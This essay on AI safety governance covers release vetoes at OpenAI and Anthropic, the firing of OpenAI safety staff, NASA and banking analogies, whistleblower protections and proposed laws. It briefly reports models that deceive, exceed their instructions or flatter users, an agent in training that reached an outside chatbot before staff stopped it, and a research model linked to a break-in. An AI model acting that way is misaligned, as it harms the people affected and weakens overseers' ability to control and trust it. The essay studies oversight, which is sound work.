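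Three days later, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task (cited in Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*).

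Here, a safety concern took priority over a release date, the opposite of what the two employees had described. The reasons also came from a named staff member responsible for safety. However, as with the delay of Astra in August, the reports don't say whether the executives needed persuading.

Jackson credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it. The objection applies even if OpenAI judged this model correctly, because the public could not have corrected a wrong judgment.

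### The dismissal of three safety staff

On 1 October, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Korbak was the technical contact for METR, an AI evaluation nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

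OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken the company's trust. It told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the details or connect the dismissals to METR or the incident. On 9 October, it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

The three replied in a joint letter and in separate posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he said. Wang said that the company accused her of reading an executive's email. She said that OpenAI had given her access to it for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT staff to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but they had not. Balesni believed that OpenAI had dismissed them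 for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI models could still be monitored, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

In the letter, the fired employees also denied leaking concerns about monitoring the Astra model to the news site The Information. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claim that the stated reasons for firing them were pretexts. OpenAI denied this and said it had not abandoned its safety commitments.

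Both sides could be partly right. Someone whose job is to explain a confidential incident to outside investigators has to share sensitive information, and may well share something that a rule forbids. The company could then cite a real breach, even if it would have overlooked the same breach by an employee whose work was less awkward for it. To tell whether this happened, we would need to know what the three shared, what the rules allowed and how OpenAI had treated other staff who did the same. The company had not disclosed any of this by 9 October.

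The dismissals could discourage other employees even if they were justified. The letter says that the way OpenAI communicated them had made current staff afraid to speak up. That claim comes from people with a grievance, but the concern is reasonable, because employees who don't know which rule their colleagues broke can't be sure how to avoid breaking it too. Some may decide it is safest to tell outside investigators as little as possible. The new pause rule depends on staff being willing to interrupt valuable work on incomplete evidence, which they are less likely to do if they fear for their jobs.

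## Who may say no: written rules, laws and what is known about whether they work

At OpenAI, the group that judges whether a new model is safe enough can recommend a delay but can't impose one. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares that decision with an official who runs the company's safety policy. Each company sets this out in its safety framework, the published rules on which safeguards a model's capabilities require and who decides.

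According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, companies commonly promise some form of oversight and regular updates, though their approaches differ. Examples of these policies include Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, Meta's Frontier AI Framework and xAI's Risk Management Framework. Companies revise these documents often, so the table gives the date of each version.

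| Company and version | Who advises | Who decides | Who else can block or reverse the decision | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board of directors | Company leadership, on the group's advice |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Board and trust, if the case relies heavily on what rivals are doing | Board, after consulting the trust |
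| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Safety researchers | Internal governance bodies | Nobody outside Google | Google |
| Meta, February 2025 | Research, product and specialist reviewers | A leadership team | No separate body | Meta |
| xAI, August 2025 | A "risk owner" for each kind of danger | Not specified | No separate body | xAI |

None of these versions gives a safety team a clear veto over its own executives, and they cover only the most serious dangers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written in 2026 to comply with Californian and European law, covers harms such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or costs over $1 billion. It would not help an engineer who sees an email assistant forward a private file to a stranger, or a tester who thinks a model flatters its users.

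### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group reads a model's test results, judges whether its safeguards are good enough and sends a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate. Company leaders appoint the group's members for one-year terms and choose its chair. They can also decide without the group, which does not have "the ability to 'filibuster'".

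The group has more power over how OpenAI classifies a model. It has the final say on whether an ambiguous case falls under the framework, and it determines whether a model has reached a "High" or "Critical" level of dangerous capability. A "High" model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one needs them during development too. This power is useful because NASA, General Motors and Boeing all lost warnings because of how someone had labelled the problem. An executive can still launch against the group's advice, but only by accepting a risk that the group has put in writing. Any employee can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation.

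The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board is above the executives and covers safety practices across the company. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, chairs the committee. It can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee would keep its power to halt a release.

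OpenAI's written rules give a veto to a committee outside its management. But the committee depends on management for most of its information, much as the officials who could have stopped the Challenger launch depended on the managers below them.

Changing the rules involves even more people. Seven officials or groups, including the head of Preparedness, can propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework. The legal department oversees the process, and the board committee sees important changes "for oversight". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, writes that the Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes. Outsiders can read that the head of Preparedness may propose changes without knowing whether that person has any staff.

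One incident is a rough test of whether staff follow OpenAI's 30-minute pause rule. On 20 September, an agent in training reached an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the work took two and a half hours, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

Perhaps the alert did not count as severe, or the new rule was not yet working everywhere. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. It saves time only after someone gives the instruction, and deciding whether to give it may have taken most of the two and a half hours.

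OpenAI's rules were also still changing. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it. This would put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed, but OpenAI called full "safety cases" of this kind an aspiration and was still writing the framework for them.

### Anthropic's officer, trust and founders

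Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives more formal power to one safety official, the responsible scaling officer. The officer and the chief executive together approve each Risk Report, the company's regular assessment of the dangers its models pose, and make the final decision on the plans that follow from it. The officer also approves relevant training and release decisions, checks major contracts against the policy and monitors whether safety work has enough resources.

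If both signatures are required, the officer has a veto. But the policy has no procedure for when the two signatories disagree, and no rule against the chief executive replacing the officer. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, one of its founders. A founder is harder to sideline than an ordinary employee, but has more to gain from the company's success.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a separate body whose trustees may not directly own Anthropic shares. It elects a majority of the board, which could dismiss the chief executive. The policy also gives the trust direct powers, such as requesting an outside review of a Risk Report and approving the reviewers.

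Anthropic's seven co-founders could outvote the trust under the plan to sell shares to the public that the company filed in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that a single special share gives them 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters. They keep this power until fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Shareholders with no interest in safety therefore can't easily force a launch, but they also can't stop the founders from launching.

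Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust, and thinks the trust resembles a good general governance body more than a safety body. If that reading is correct, the trust can restrain one reckless executive but not a company whose founders and staff agree. Selective hiring makes such agreement more likely.

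The chief executive and the officer also propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. The April revision gave the trust its power over outside reviews. The July revision requires that at least 200 employees see the unredacted Risk Reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance. Anthropic said some of the information was too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. It publishes every old version with the changes marked, so outsiders can at least see whether a rule has been tightened or loosened.

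### When a rival is less careful

Both companies allow themselves to do less on safety if other developers do less. OpenAI can lower a safeguard if it confirms that a rival has released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

Suppose one company's safeguards stop 99 per cent of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival's stop 60 per cent. The clause would let the first company go down to 61 per cent. If the rival had the same clause, it couldn't respond by going lower, because it would have to stay above the first company. Two companies that both follow the clause therefore can't keep undercutting each other, but the least careful company in the industry can still determine how far all the others may lower their safeguards.

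Anthropic promises to delay a very capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its close rivals have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Most AI companies probably believe they are in a close race with at least one careless rival. In that situation, Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing but makes no firm promise.

In such a race, Anthropic may argue that its own model adds little to the risk that rivals already create. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both approve the Risk Report, a safeguard that GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also highlights. This is the trust's clearest veto, and it applies when the excuse "someone else will do it anyway" is most tempting. But the executives who want to proceed also write the report, so they decide how much it appears to rely on that excuse.

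Google DeepMind's framework similarly says that the company's adoption of its safety measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Meta's criterion is whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a danger may no longer count once a rival's model also creates it.

### An independent safety authority with its own budget

The Columbia board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body able to grant exceptions to them. It would also verify that each shuttle was ready to launch and decide what counted as an anomaly. NASA headquarters would fund it.

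NASA first gave this authority to selected senior engineers under its chief engineer. It soon moved the authority to engineering and safety officials at each centre, whose funding is separate from that of the projects they check. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can appeal through successive levels, up to NASA's administrator.

A launch in July 2006 tested the new arrangements. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against flying Discovery until engineers had redesigned some foam on its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He argued that the foam threatened the shuttle more than the crew, who could shelter on the space station, and that a delay would create worse schedule pressure later. Scolese and O'Connor said publicly that NASA was accepting the risk "with its eyes wide open". Discovery returned safely.

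The safety officials were independent but had no veto. However, the person with the authority to decide heard the objection directly from those who held it, and he had to defend his reasons in public. Neither happened before the Challenger launch or during Columbia's last flight.

The shuttle's later record doesn't show whether the reform made it safer. NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights and none in the 22 flights after Columbia. If the risk had stayed at 2 in 113, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about 68 per cent. The comparisons of rocket checkers and bank risk officers also favour independence, but both results could arise because careful organisations choose to have stronger checkers.

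The main objection is that people outside a project know less about it, so they may miss a danger that an insider would notice or object to things that don't matter. An AI company also has no equivalent of NASA's headquarters, since the chief executive who wants the launch usually controls the safety budget too. The closest substitute would be for the board to fix the safety team's budget and computing power a year in advance and require board approval for any cut.

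### One answerable person

British banks have had to name the people responsible for each part of their business since March 2016, under the Senior Managers Regime. A parliamentary commission proposed the regime after the financial crisis, because senior bankers could blame collective decisions or say they hadn't known what was happening. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and a written statement of responsibilities. The bank must keep a map of these responsibilities so that regulators can check for gaps. If the bank breaks a rule, regulators can punish the manager in charge of that area if they didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it.

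In the invented AI company, someone's statement would have included the risk of releasing the email assistant. That person could not have used the committee's minutes as a defence, so they would have had a reason to ask for the reviewer's full report.

The evidence that the regime works is mostly opinion. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that run the regime, about 95 per cent of the firms surveyed thought it had improved individual behaviour. But firms have a reason to please their regulator, and the survey could not compare them with similar banks outside the regime. Regulators have punished very few senior managers, which could mean that managers are behaving better or that cases are hard to prove. The government had planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped the idea before the regime began.

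One of those few cases illustrates the worry about scapegoats. In 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed and locked many of them out. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million. They also fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 for relying on a supplier's assurances that it was ready without checking them properly. This was a failure on his part, much like accepting "review complete, no blockers", but TSB's board had also approved the move, and other executives had wanted it to go ahead.

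Escaping blame by delegating is somewhat harder under the British regime than in Bartling and Fischbacher's experiment, because a manager who delegates a task must still supervise it, and the chief executive also has a statement of responsibilities. An AI company that names a head of safety as the owner of a risk without copying those features would gain little beyond someone to blame. The named person also needs the power to act, which the safety lead had in the experiments with AI agents.

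Accountability also has administrative costs. In July 2025, the British government proposed halving the regime's burden on firms while keeping the principle of individual responsibility.

### Internal audit and the three lines

Many large companies divide risk management into three "lines". The first is the teams that build a product, who are responsible for its risks. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who advise and challenge those teams. The third is the internal auditors, who check whether the arrangement works and report to the board instead of to management.

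Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023) that AI companies should adopt this model to find gaps in risk coverage. His companion article, *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes that auditors could also give the board a more accurate view of the company's risks and receive reports from whistleblowers. In the invented company, an auditor might compare the reviewer's six pages with the one-line summary the committee saw, and tell the board what the summary left out.

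Auditors are better at finding bad habits than at stopping a particular launch. Suppose a company makes 200 launches a year, and in 20 of them a summary leaves out a reviewer's request for more time. An auditor who examines 20 launches at random has about an 89 per cent chance of finding at least one of these omissions. If there is only one such omission a year, the chance is 10 per cent, and the auditor would find it only after the product had gone on sale.

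The evidence comes from outside AI. Matthew Ege (2015) found less misconduct by managers at US companies with better internal audit departments, although well-run companies may simply have both. But the parliamentary commission that proposed the Senior Managers Regime thought the three lines of defence had given banks "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that the model had blurred responsibility and that risk and audit staff lacked the standing to challenge the people making money.

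The main objection is that each of the three lines of checkers can assume that the others are being careful, as can the people at each approval gate. This is a serious objection for companies that already suffer from diffusion of responsibility. Schuett acknowledges that audit adds friction and that senior managers may capture the auditors, but he still considers audit an obvious first step. It also costs little compared with a major accident.

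AI companies have adopted parts of the idea. The European Union's code of practice for the most advanced models, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, calls for companies to assign separate people to take responsibility for risks, monitor them and provide independent assurance. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year to check whether it followed its policy's main procedures. The reviewers don't assess whether the company made good decisions, so a similar review might have found little wrong with the Challenger launch.

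### Protected reporting

The people who see a danger first often have the most to lose by reporting it. Whistleblower laws are meant to reduce that loss, which is c in the volunteer's dilemma, by making retaliation illegal and giving staff a safe place to report.

Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has protected some AI employees from retaliation for making reports. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and send each person who makes a report monthly updates on their response. An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that the report contributed to it. The company must then provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. These rules of proof would matter in a dispute like the one over OpenAI's three dismissed safety staff.

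However, the law's special protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious incidents, and only reports of catastrophic danger or of violations of the law itself. An engineer on the calendar feature who noticed a danger by chance would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The special protection applies to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or colleagues with the power to supervise the employee or correct the problem. It does not cover reports to journalists or to private evaluators such as METR.

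New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires safety plans and incident reports but has no whistleblower provisions of its own. Employees depend on the state's general labour law, which protects those who report a substantial danger to public safety. In the European Union, the AI Office opened a confidential reporting channel in November 2025, and the general whistleblower directive has covered violations of the AI Act since August 2026.

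There seems to be no public count of how many employees of AI companies have used any of these protections. California's attorney general must publish yearly totals, but only from 2027. The totals will be hard to interpret, because a small number could mean that companies are safe, that staff are afraid or that staff don't know the law.

The companies' own rules go further in some respects. Anthropic lets staff report violations of its policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns publicly. 日本時事新聞 reports that any OpenAI employee can propose that the company publish an incident, and that the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to do so. An employer's promise is weaker than a law, though, because the employer also investigates whether it has kept the promise.

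The main objection to relying on whistleblowers is that legal protection comes late. Someone who wins a lawsuit after two years has still lost two years of work in an industry with few employers. Legal protection also gives whistleblowers no power over a launch.

### Moving the veto outside the company

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that companies should no longer make some decisions alone (Amodei, 2026). He opposes a general pause but proposes laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

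A regulator's veto, unlike one inside a single company, would also bind rivals, so executives would have less reason to override a warning for fear of falling behind.

On 30 November, Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks to improve protections against unauthorised hacking. Amodei said he might extend the delay if he was not satisfied with the company's progress by January (Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company can therefore slow down without a law requiring it to, at least for a few weeks. But according to Mowshowitz, its share filing indicates it will accept evaluators unilaterally and adopt the rest of the plan only if the whole industry does.

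Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes two proposals in the US Congress that would create similar powers. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. OpenAI also supports government evaluations before release in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, and promises more specific proposals on the pace of development.

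David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term means that a regulator serves the industry it is supposed to control. The worry is that leading companies will help to write rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals can't. Compliance costs of $20 million a year would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $20 billion but 20 per cent for one earning $100 million. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting small companies, and California applies its strictest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A rule that would benefit a company should be examined closely, but it isn't necessarily a bad rule.

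Capture can also make a regulator too gentle with the companies it oversees, as the Federal Aviation Administration sometimes was with Boeing. Evaluators who spend years inside an AI company might come to see its problems as normal, or hope for a job there. The US nuclear regulator faces the same risk with the inspectors it stations at power plants. It pays them itself and limits each to seven years at one plant. An AI regulator could copy both rules, though it might struggle to match AI companies' salaries.

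As of 5 December 2026, very little of this outside control existed in law.

| Rule or proposal | Status | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| California's Senate Bill 53 | In force since January 2026 | None, but fines of up to $1 million for each violation, including breaking a company's own published framework |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Applied since August 2025, enforceable by the European Commission since August 2026 | The Commission can restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market |
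| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | None |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Power to block dangerous models and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| Amodei's plan | Proposal | Power to block risky training |

California's law makes a voluntary promise somewhat harder to break, but a company can avoid a violation by changing the promise first, if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for the smallest company that the strictest rules cover.

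The European Commission has the strongest veto in force, but that veto mainly covers models that companies put on the market. It might not have covered the unreleased research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's own staff decided whether to stop that test and when to restart it.
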